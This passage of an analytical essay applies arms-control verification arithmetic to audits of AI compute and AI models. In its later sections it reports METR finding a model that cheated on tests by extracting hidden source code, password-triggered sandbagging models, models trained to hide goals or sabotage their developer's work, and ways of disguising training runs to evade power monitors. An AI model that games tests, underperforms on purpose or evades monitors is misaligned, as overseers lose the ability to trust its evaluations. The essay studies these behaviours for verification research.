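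If the American charge was right, Russia's main penalty was that the United States stopped holding back from such missiles itself, five years after the accusation. That may have been a light penalty for a government that wanted the missiles. If the charge was false, Russia still stayed in the treaty and denied the charge until the United States had announced its own exit, rather than leaving to avoid the consequences.

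New START capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, arguing that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. It also complained that Washington was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases. The United States found Russia non-compliant and withheld data in return. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

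Russia complained about one-sided inspection rights and about the safety of its bombers in a war it had started. Those complaints are weak evidence that honest parties leave when they fear a mistaken finding.

### What a guilty member will accept

Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, is a useful comparison because nobody disputed the facts. Canada had promised to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 at 6 per cent below their 1990 level, and its own figures showed that it would miss this target by a wide margin. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, and would lose the right to sell emission permits. Canada gave a year's notice in December 2011 and left 16 days before the period ended. Its government claimed that leaving saved about 14 billion Canadian dollars in permits.

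For Canada, p was close to 1 and q was close to 0, so the ceiling was very high. Canada left anyway because leaving was cheaper than complying or accepting the consequences.

A member facing a penalty will accept it only if leaving would be worse. If it can leave freely and leaving ends the penalty, it will accept at most what future membership is worth to it, which is roughly S. In the forum post's example about AI developers, S was 0.28 and the penalty floor was 1.02. Even perfect inspectors would lower the floor only to 0.45. So a penalty that ends when the party leaves could not deter cheating in that example, however severe its stated terms.

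An innocent party can also escape the penalty by leaving. It loses at most S, with probability q, so it still gains on average by joining. A penalty that a party can avoid by leaving therefore never reaches the ceiling.

Other penalties also reach states outside the agreement. The Security Council sanctioned North Korea after its exit, and Iran could expect more pressure if it left. Suppose an innocent outsider runs a risk r of suffering the same penalty F. Joining is better than staying out if S − qF exceeds −rF. The ceiling on F becomes S/(q − r), and it disappears if outsiders are at least as likely to suffer the penalty as honest members. With S at 0.28, q at 6 per cent and r at 4 per cent, the ceiling rises from 4.67 to 14.

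The ceiling matters most for penalties that only members risk and cannot escape by leaving, such as losing a deposit. None of the treaties in the table requires a deposit.

### Inspections that endanger the inspected

Inspection can make membership unattractive even if nobody is ever falsely accused. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that can respond with sanctions, an arms race or war. The two can instead agree that the first state will not arm and the rival will make concessions in return. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal.

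If monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Both sides would save the cost of an arms race, and the state could open its territory until its rival's chance of detecting a violation was high enough to deter one. In practice, an inspector at a military base also learns how to attack it. The rival cannot credibly promise not to use that knowledge, so the state refuses access.

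Their model contains no false accusations, so q is zero and the ceiling S/q is infinite as long as S is positive. But S falls as access increases, and it can become negative. They note that a high rate of false accusations would make deals harder still.

To see how this affects the range of penalties, suppose that a violation is worth 0.45, q is 5 per cent, and every ten percentage points of detection reduces an honest member's security by 0.05.

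| Chance of catching a violator (p) | Membership surplus (S) | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.055 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.60 | none: the party stays out |

Inspectors need only an even chance of catching a violator if other governments would impose a penalty of 2, but they need to catch more than 80 per cent of violators if the penalty would be no more than 0.6. They would need more access to do that, and no honest party would admit them. A low cap on penalties can therefore indirectly keep honest parties from joining. Field Test 34 found the same tension between access and secrecy.

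Coe and Vaynman's best example is Iraq. The office that was supposed to hide Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated it would learn how to reach him. Washington was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at the sites where inspections put him most at risk, including his palaces. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

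In the INF negotiations, the United States proposed in the early 1980s that inspections be allowed at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept such visits itself. The two sides later agreed on narrower access, and the Americans devised a sensor that would recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

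The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though fear of inspection could have caused a much smaller share. Governments may also cite spying when they have other reasons to refuse inspections. But documents from several countries show that governments also worried about spying in private, which makes the concern harder to dismiss as an excuse.

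An independent inspectorate could avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that the state would have to trust the inspectorate with its secrets, and Iran says it does not trust the IAEA with its own.

### Enforcement or management

States mostly comply even though penalties are weak. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that a treaty needs an acceptable overall level of compliance, not perfect obedience. They attribute most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of administrative capacity or circumstances beyond a government's control, and consider negotiation and technical help better remedies for these than punishment. South Korea's small, undeclared experiments arguably fit this account, since it disclosed some of them voluntarily and the Board settled the matter without a finding of non-compliance.

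Chayes and Chayes also think openness deters deliberate violators even without sanctions, because a violator who expects early discovery expects to gain less. This lowers G in the formula for the floor. Openness has this effect when the other side has time to respond before the violator benefits, as with a battleship that takes years to build.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. Most treaties require only small changes from what members would have done anyway, so members gain little by cheating. Downs and his colleagues call an agreement "deep" if it requires a large change. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and punish cheating by raising tariffs again for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent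 needs the threat of two periods of punishment. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

The figures depend on invented payoffs, but the direction of the result holds whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. A treaty does not have to specify the punishment. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits the three with showing that the expectation of punishment helped sustain some US-Soviet agreements that had no formal enforcement clauses.

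The two schools disagree mainly about what would happen if treaties demanded more, and less about minor breaches. Downs and his colleagues have the better argument on that question, because a government giving up a weapon it badly wants is more like North Korea than like a government that files a form late.

Demanding agreements should also need more verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. The paper came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. They gave the most weight to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access, and somewhat less to automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life cycle. They chose the weights themselves, and users of their online tool can change them.

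| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could each insist on inspecting the other.

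The top four agreements have all ended, while the bottom three are still in force. This does not show that intrusive inspection drives members away. START I ran its full term, and New START replaced it. The Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons from a place where few governments wanted to put them, so members have little reason to cheat or leave. The scores also describe the written rules and do not include estimates of p or q.

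### Low caps or a binding ceiling

None of these exits is a clear case of an honest party leaving because it feared a wrongful penalty. North Korea and Canada left as violators or to avoid formally becoming violators. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it, and left the Iran deal in 2018 while Iran was complying. Iran might yet leave partly out of fear, but it fears being bombed, which could happen whether it stays or leaves.

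The evidence that caps on penalties are low and uneven is much stronger. The first finding against North Korea led to a request and then to aid, and the latest referral of Iran may lead to nothing. Earlier sanctions on Iran were severe, however, so the caps are not low for every state. Chayes and Chayes observed that sanctions work best against states that are economically vulnerable and politically weak.

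The ceiling on penalties could still have had an effect before anyone signed. Governments that feared mistaken findings may have insisted on weak penalty clauses and an easy exit, in which case honest members would have had no reason to leave later. But governments that did not want to be obliged to punish their friends would have written the same clauses. To tell these motives apart, historians would need to find negotiators who rejected an automatic penalty specifically because inspectors might be wrong. The Soviet objections to test-ban inspections in 1963 came close, but they concerned spying rather than mistaken findings.

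## Why the figures transfer poorly to audits of AI computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. An agreement to limit such training could include compute audits, in which inspectors check where the chips are, how many there are and what their owners use them for. Part of this work resembles counting plutonium containers, and the arithmetic for that part carries over well. For the rest, auditors have no equivalent of some things nuclear inspectors could take for granted, such as a fixed estimate of how much material makes a bomb.

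### The steps of an audit

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments such as those of the United States and China might check each other. Inspectors would first locate the chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Alternatively, they could check locations remotely by timing how quickly chips answer signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the server. Visits could begin almost immediately, while remote checks need chips that even a government cannot tamper with. Network congestion can also make a chip in its declared location seem farther away than it is, so a strict cut-off would produce false alarms.

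Inspectors would next exclude sites that could not support a large training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a model together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

At the remaining sites, operators would record what each chip did. Inspectors would re-run a sample of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trusted, and might use power meters to check the rest. The operator would have to show that the unexplained chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) were too few for a forbidden training run. Part of this plan comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare snapshots from a sample of chips with the owner's training records.

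*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that models and outputs came from the work the operator reported, and that the models have the required properties. For undeclared computing, they have to confirm that known data centres did only the reported work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

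Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- external sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They believe each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they expect that, for now, a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers.

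### Sampling declared chips

Suppose that 1 per cent of declared chips are doing forbidden work and that checking a chip always gives the right answer. Inspectors who check n chips at random miss all the forbidden work with probability 0.99^n, which falls to 10 per cent after about 229 checks. The number of checks needed is practically the same for 50,000 chips as for five million. This calculation applies the IAEA's sampling rule for plutonium containers to chips.

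Records make the rule more useful. Inspectors who sample from a year of recorded chip-hours can discover forbidden work that ended months earlier, and the operator's odds of being caught are the same whether the work was done in one week or spread over the year. A nuclear inspector who makes 18 visits a year would find it much harder to detect a violation that is visible on only one of them.

The figure of 229 holds only if a check always recognises forbidden work. If it does so only half the time, inspectors need about 460 checks. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing companies that sell access to AI models, considers a far weaker check, which catches 1 per cent of improper responses and never flags a proper one. About 3,000 of these checks give a 95 per cent chance of detection if a tenth of all responses are improper, but about 30,000 are needed if only one in a hundred is. A company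 may produce billions of responses a day, so even 30,000 checks could be practical.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a check catches all forbidden work but also flags 1 per cent of chips doing permitted work. Over 229 checks, an honest operator then has a 90 per cent chance of at least one flag, and an operator with forbidden work on 1 per cent of its chips has a 99 per cent chance. If a single flag led to a penalty, the penalty would have to be at least 11 times the gain from cheating and at most 1.1 times the membership surplus, which is possible only if the surplus is at least about ten times the gain. Inspectors would therefore need a second, more careful check before making a finding.

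### Chips that nobody declared

A random sample of declared chips cannot include an undeclared one, whether inspectors check 229 chips or 229,000. Inspectors in Iraq had the same problem before 1991, when they correctly accounted for the declared reactor fuel but missed the weapons programme.

This limits the whole audit because a violator can exploit whichever of Baker and colleagues' tasks is done worst. A verification regime therefore detects violations about as well as its weakest part does. If forbidden work has a 90 per cent chance of discovery on declared chips and a 10 per cent chance in a hidden data centre, the violator will hide the data centre. The penalty floor is then ten times the gain instead of 1.1 times, and raising the chance of discovery on declared chips to 99 per cent would not lower it.

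The figure is approximate because the hidden route costs more. If a hidden data centre brought only 40 per cent of the gain available on declared chips, the penalty floor would be four times the original gain.

Several layers of checking can improve the weak detection of hidden data centres. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence can all reveal one, although Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of all three unclear. Suppose that each has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a violator and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly implicating an honest party. With one source, the penalty has a floor of 5.6 times the gain and a ceiling of 50 times the surplus. With three independent sources, any of which could lead to a penalty, detection rises to 49 per cent and false accusations to 6 per cent, so the floor falls to 2.3 and the ceiling to 17. But a small and loyal team could evade all three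 at once, and then the second and third sources would add little.

Finding undeclared chips would be easier if inspectors knew how many existed. Scher and Thiergart would locate the chips at one point in time and then track them, but many chips were sold before anyone had a reason to record where they went. American export controls also give some buyers a motive to smuggle chips, so sales records are a less reliable guide to where chips ended up.

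Nuclear inspectors also depend on an initial declaration, but they can sometimes check it against the nuclear material. They caught North Korea in 1992 because they could tell from its plutonium when the material had been separated from spent fuel, and this did not match the official account. A chip carries no comparable trace of its past calculations unless someone has designed it to keep a log.

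Suppose manufacturers sold two million chips and inspectors can find 99 per cent of them. The missing 20,000 might be broken, resold, wrongly recorded or running in a hidden data centre. As with plutonium that a reprocessing plant cannot account for, treating every shortfall as a violation would punish countries for bad paperwork. Ignoring the missing chips would be risky if 20,000 were enough for a forbidden training run.

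### A threshold that keeps moving

The IAEA can use the same figure, 8 kg of plutonium, as a bomb's worth every year, while AI rules use the number of operations in a training run as a rough substitute for how dangerous the model might be. A US order issued in 2023 and revoked in 2025 required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. But better algorithms allow developers to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper therefore predicts that governments will have to revise which chips they monitor.

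The effect on an audit depends on whether the chips are declared. The table shows what happens as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, assuming a declared fleet of 100,000 A100s. The A100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

| Operations needed | Share of the fleet's yearly capacity | Decisive checks for 90% detection | Undeclared chips that could do it in a year |
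|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10% | 22 | 10,200 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 5% | 45 | 5,100 |
| 10^25 | 1% | 226 | 1,020 |
| 10^24 | 0.1% | 2,265 | 102 |

This count assumes that the chips work at full speed all year. Real training is slower, so a violator would need more chips, while newer, faster chips would reduce the number. Neither changes the pattern. As algorithms improve, inspectors can keep up on declared chips by checking more samples, but to find undeclared chips they have to look for ever smaller data centres. Governments could lower the legal threshold to match, but that would bring many more harmless projects under inspection and reduce what their owners gain from the agreement.

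An audit that accounts for nearly all declared computing can also leave too much unexplained. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could overlook. Every operation uses energy, so total energy limits total work. But the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, and inspectors reading a meter know only a range. As a share of the machine's capacity, the hidden work that the energy total cannot rule out is at most

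h × (r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + overhead

Here h is the share of capacity that declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy use per hidden operation. The last term covers uncertainty about energy for cooling and idling. The first term alone is 25 per cent if h is 50 per cent, declared operations may use 20 per cent more or less energy than average, and hidden ones use 20 per cent less. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, which sets a second limit.

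Based on energy use measured on A100s, the worst-case bound on hidden computation was 116 per cent of declared capacity. It can exceed 100 per cent because some kinds of operation run faster than the declared kind. The bound combines extremes that might not occur together, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. The bound fell to 5.9 per cent when inspectors could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions.

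Over a year, 5.9 per cent of the fleet in the table would amount to 5.8 × 10^25 operations, more than half of the old American reporting threshold, and 41 per cent would be four times the threshold. Plutonium accounting has the same weakness at large plants. Because the uncertainty about how much energy the computing uses comes from the operator's choices, inspectors could not average it out by watching for longer.

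### Telling training from permitted work

The chips that train a model can also run it after training, a use called inference. An agreement might restrict training but permit inference, so counting chips would not be enough to check compliance. Four studies from 2026 tested whether training can be distinguished from inference using electrical and other physical signals, and in each study the researchers disguised some of the training.

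*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors built into nine types of Nvidia chip, which record power, temperature and activity once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured one chip with an external probe clamped around its power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but trained its software only on declared work, and the software flagged anything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

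| Study | Data | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | About 1,400 runs on nine chip types | 98.9% overall; 43–87% for the hardest unfamiliar disguises | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 honest and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds | 97% of honest recordings sorted correctly; 48–88% of the hardest disguise caught, or at least 98% with an added rule | Added rule set so that it flagged no permitted work |
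| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one chip | All 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power readings | At least 96% of undisguised training in five minutes; at least 87% of the best-disguised runs in a day | 1% per five minutes; 0.1% per day-long run |

These rates appear to allow a wide range of penalties. If Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent also applied to the hardest disguises, where detection is 43 per cent, the floor would be 2.5 times the gain and the ceiling 33 times the membership surplus. For plutonium accounting at a large plant, the floor was about 90 times the gain.

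But these are rates of alarms over short periods. Rahman and Tajdari's software judged stretches of 30 seconds, and a day contains 2,880 of them. At 3.06 per cent, a chip doing only permitted work would cause about 88 false alarms a day, and a fleet of 100,000 would cause almost nine million. Kimpson's rate was much lower, at one alarm in 8.8 hours, but the same fleet would still produce about 270,000 a day. His chip was also idle for most of those hours. It ran declared inference for less than half an hour without an alarm, and a test that short is compatible with a true rate of about six alarms an hour.

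False alarms probably cluster, because an unusual but permitted program may look like training every time it runs. Kimpson and colleagues found this weakness in their own method, which looks for the regular rise and fall in power that training causes, but also picks up other work with a similar rhythm. One investigation of such a program could clear thousands of alarms at once. Without it, the program's owner would be under permanent suspicion, like a country whose rock made its nuclear tests look too large. For an operator with no such work, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a day gives a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the errors are independent.

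A disguised training run also differs from an earthquake because the person disguising it can study the detector. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained their detection software on them. The software detected every disguise it had learned from examples. Its detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who knew how an earlier version worked. Each identification curve therefore describes a particular set of disguises, and an inspectorate can measure its detection rate only for disguises it has thought of.

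However, disguising a training run can slow it or require more computing. In Gargiulo and Kulp's test, disguise slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The disguise that worked best against the simulated meter did not slow training, but in small-scale trials the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well. Both effects reduce the net gain from violation and so lower the penalty floor. Large training runs may also be harder to disguise than small ones. When Rahman and Tajdari spread the work over as many as eight chips, their software detected at least 99.6 per cent of it, even with disguises it had not encountered before. Only simulated tests came near the thousands of chips that a leading model requires.

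Kimpson also showed that inspectors can't take a lack of alarms as a good sign. The monitor needed recordings of all the declared work to learn what was normal. When he left part of that work out of one set of recordings but used it to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms. Inspectors could expose this fault by running some training themselves, because the faulty monitor flagged 0.17 per cent of such known training while the working one flagged all of it.

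Even a working monitor of this kind shows only that a chip did something its owner had not declared. Kimpson compares its alarms to anomalies in IAEA safeguards, which prompt an investigation and may have an innocent cause. None of the four studies measured how well investigators would distinguish innocent causes from violations, so none provides a value for p or q.

### Checking reported outputs

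Operators could claim that their chips spent the year answering customers' questions. Inspectors could test this by giving the same questions to the same model and comparing the answers. But the answers might differ even if the claim is true, because chips round numbers, and doing the same sums in a different order can change a word in the answer.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, reduced the problem by giving the operator and the inspector the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. More than 98 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) then matched. They tested three models under nine configurations each, with about a million tokens per configuration. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the method could recognise a cheaper, more coarsely rounded version of a model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Smaller changes took thousands of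 tokens to detect, and some were hard to separate from the differences that arise when an honest operator and the inspector use different chips.

For the largest model, one set of software that an honest operator might use produced differences about as large as those from one of the violations. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main standard for honest behaviour and noted that users have to decide which differences to accept. An operator using it would pass or fail depending on that decision, much as Soviet compliance depended on what "impedes" meant. Most of the violations in the study were faults that the researchers introduced without trying to conceal them, though the method did withstand one simple attempt at deception.

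Inspectors may be able to avoid these judgements. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that outputs are exactly reproducible if the inspector knows all the relevant details of the chips and software. The researchers predicted the outputs of four types of Nvidia chip by imitating their rounding on an ordinary processor. Each check would then either pass or fail, as the figure of 229 requires. An honest operator who recorded a setting wrongly would also fail, so inspectors would still need to let operators correct their records.

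Two other studies assume a dishonest server from the start. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who steals a model by hiding pieces of it in ordinary answers. For one model, the paper's checks cut the amount that could leak to less than 0.5 per cent of what could leak without them. The paper estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This kind of check helps even if it never catches the thief, because it slows the violation so much that it may not be worth committing.

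*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the accumulation of false alarms. Its test can run after every answer, indefinitely, while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level that inspectors choose in advance. The trade-off is that the test needs more evidence to detect weak violations, and it missed some very slow leaks within 250 answers. An honest operator is much better off with this test than with 229 separate checks that each have a 1 per cent error rate, because the penalty ceiling depends on the total risk of a false alarm.

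### Where auditors could do better than nuclear inspectors

Compute auditors would have some advantages over IAEA inspectors. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so auditors could register each chip as it left the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which they think may be hard to find. IAEA inspectors never had so few suppliers to monitor, since many countries can mine uranium.

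Registration at the factory would not remove the chips already in circulation. These will wear out, but better algorithms will make those that still work more useful. If, each year, a tenth of the hidden chips failed and the computing power needed to train a dangerous model halved, the number of such models the remaining chips could train would still grow by 80 per cent a year. Registration therefore helps most if it starts early.

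The number of chips involved also helps inspectors, at least for now. Kimpson and colleagues assume in their simulation that a chip and its overhead draw up to 1.1 kilowatts. At that rate, the 10,200 chips in the first row of the earlier table would need 11 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company or anyone looking for unusual demand. The 102 chips in the last row would need about 0.1 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

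Inspectors might also make forbidden work impractical on declared chips. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer questions in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another and very slow ones to the outside. The group could then serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run. They think minor changes to existing technology would be enough. Inspectors would have to check cables and switches, which is more like counting missiles than interpreting power readings. MIRI also favours chips that can only run models, but notes that the specialised chips now on sale do not prevent a determined government from training with them.

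Access can make up for some of the missing technology, because inspectors who can enter a data centre and examine its records need to infer less from a meter outside. But the code, data and models they might see are among an AI developer's most valuable secrets. The officials who ran the 1967 trial with nuclear weapons faced the same trade-off between better inspection and better secrecy. Re-running work in a jointly trusted data centre could ease this trade-off, if rival governments could agree on how to build one.

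Complete records, exact re-runs and a few hundred random checks could give auditors a 90 per cent detection rate for a large training run on declared chips, with almost no false accusations. No reprocessing plant comes close to that for the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. But auditors would depend on informants and intelligence to find a small run on undeclared chips, as nuclear inspectors have. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods to need years of research before anyone can use them. Until chips are registered, each new one adds to the stock that a later agreement would have to trace.

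## Why the figures transfer even less well to audits of AI models

Inspectors could have a complete record of what every chip did and still not know what the resulting model can do or how it behaves. To find out, they need to audit the model, mostly by giving it tasks and judging its responses. An agreement could require auditors to assess whether a model exceeds a capability limit, whether it has a harmful tendency, or whether its developer reported truthfully.

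| Question | A miss | A false accusation | Can anyone establish the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model exceed a capability limit? | It could do more than it did in the test | It memorised the answers or exploited a faulty test | Success on a fair test proves the capability, but failure does not prove its absence |
| Does it have a harmful tendency? | Auditors never tried the situation that triggers it | Auditors mistook an error or a harmless quirk for a tendency | Mainly for flaws that researchers planted, and not always then |
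| Did the developer report truthfully? | Auditors accepted a false or selective report | Auditors treated an honest mistake as a lie | Often, if records exist and auditors can see them |

Harmful tendencies are the hardest to judge, because people may disagree about what counts as one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that nobody can test a deception detector without clear examples of honest and deceptive models. A model that researchers trained to deceive might intend to mislead, or it might only have learned a reflex. Seismologists who estimated the size of American nuclear tests could at least compare their estimates with the true yields.

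### One model, three scores

The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column applies a hypothetical legal limit of 24 hours.

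| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Within the limit |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Over the limit |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over the limit |

Both intervals include 24 hours. If we treat each as a lopsided bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model has about a one in eight chance of being over the limit under the standard rule, and about a nine in ten chance if cheating is left out. The developer could therefore look probably innocent or probably guilty on the same test runs, depending on how cheating is treated.

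Each rule has some merit. Counting cheating as failure measures whether the model does the work as instructed, but a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule would benefit a developer near the limit whose model cheats. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it avoided, although finding a way round a restriction may itself be a dangerous skill. Excluding cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative to METR.

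An agreement could choose a rule in advance, which would make the verdict more predictable but not more accurate. It would also have to specify the instructions given to the model, since METR believes these can affect how often a model cheats. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It used other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

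The tasks in a test can be faulty too. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the set as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen material from it in training. According to the website Useful Machines, OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that one of its models had not consistently solved and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16 per cent of the whole set. If no correct solution could pass those tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

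OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A separate audit, described on the discussion page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

Suppose a rule prohibits models that score over 60 per cent on a test in which 30 per cent of the tasks are impossible. A model that can solve 80 per cent of the other tasks will score 56 per cent and pass. Leaked answers raise scores instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the software projects' histories. A developer's model could exceed a limit that way without having the prohibited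 ability.

### Looking for planted flaws

Researchers can measure how often auditors miss a harmful tendency by planting one themselves, much as the organisers of Field Test 34 built fake warheads. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave four human teams a model with a hidden goal, and three of them found the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the auditors were AI agents that could chat with the model and examine its internal workings and training data. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded 42 per cent. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review many suspicious transcripts.

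In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, its ten guesses included the right one in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which used another AI to write varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

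Success rates varied widely around these averages. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which kind of training best represents the difficulty of auditing future models.

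All 56 models were flawed, so q can't be estimated from these figures. An agent that has to make ten guesses will list ten suspected flaws even when the model has none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include clean models. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied "sandbagging", in which a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared three clean models and two that underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, flagged all three clean models, and recommended only the other sandbagger for release.

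The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer exposed the sandbagger they had missed, and they cleared one of the clean models. But they withdrew their correct accusation against the other sandbagger because they ran out of time to retrain it on the task where it was underperforming.

Anthropic had more success with an easier test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two clean ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who normally audits the company's models then correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because thousands of transcripts showing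 odd behavior obscured the evidence against the other two.

| Study | Auditor | Flaws found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hidden goal | One AI agent; many agents pooled | 13%; 42% of attempts | No clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with chat; with best tool | 35.5%; 58.0% of runs | No clean models |
| Taylor and colleagues, no retraining | Human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
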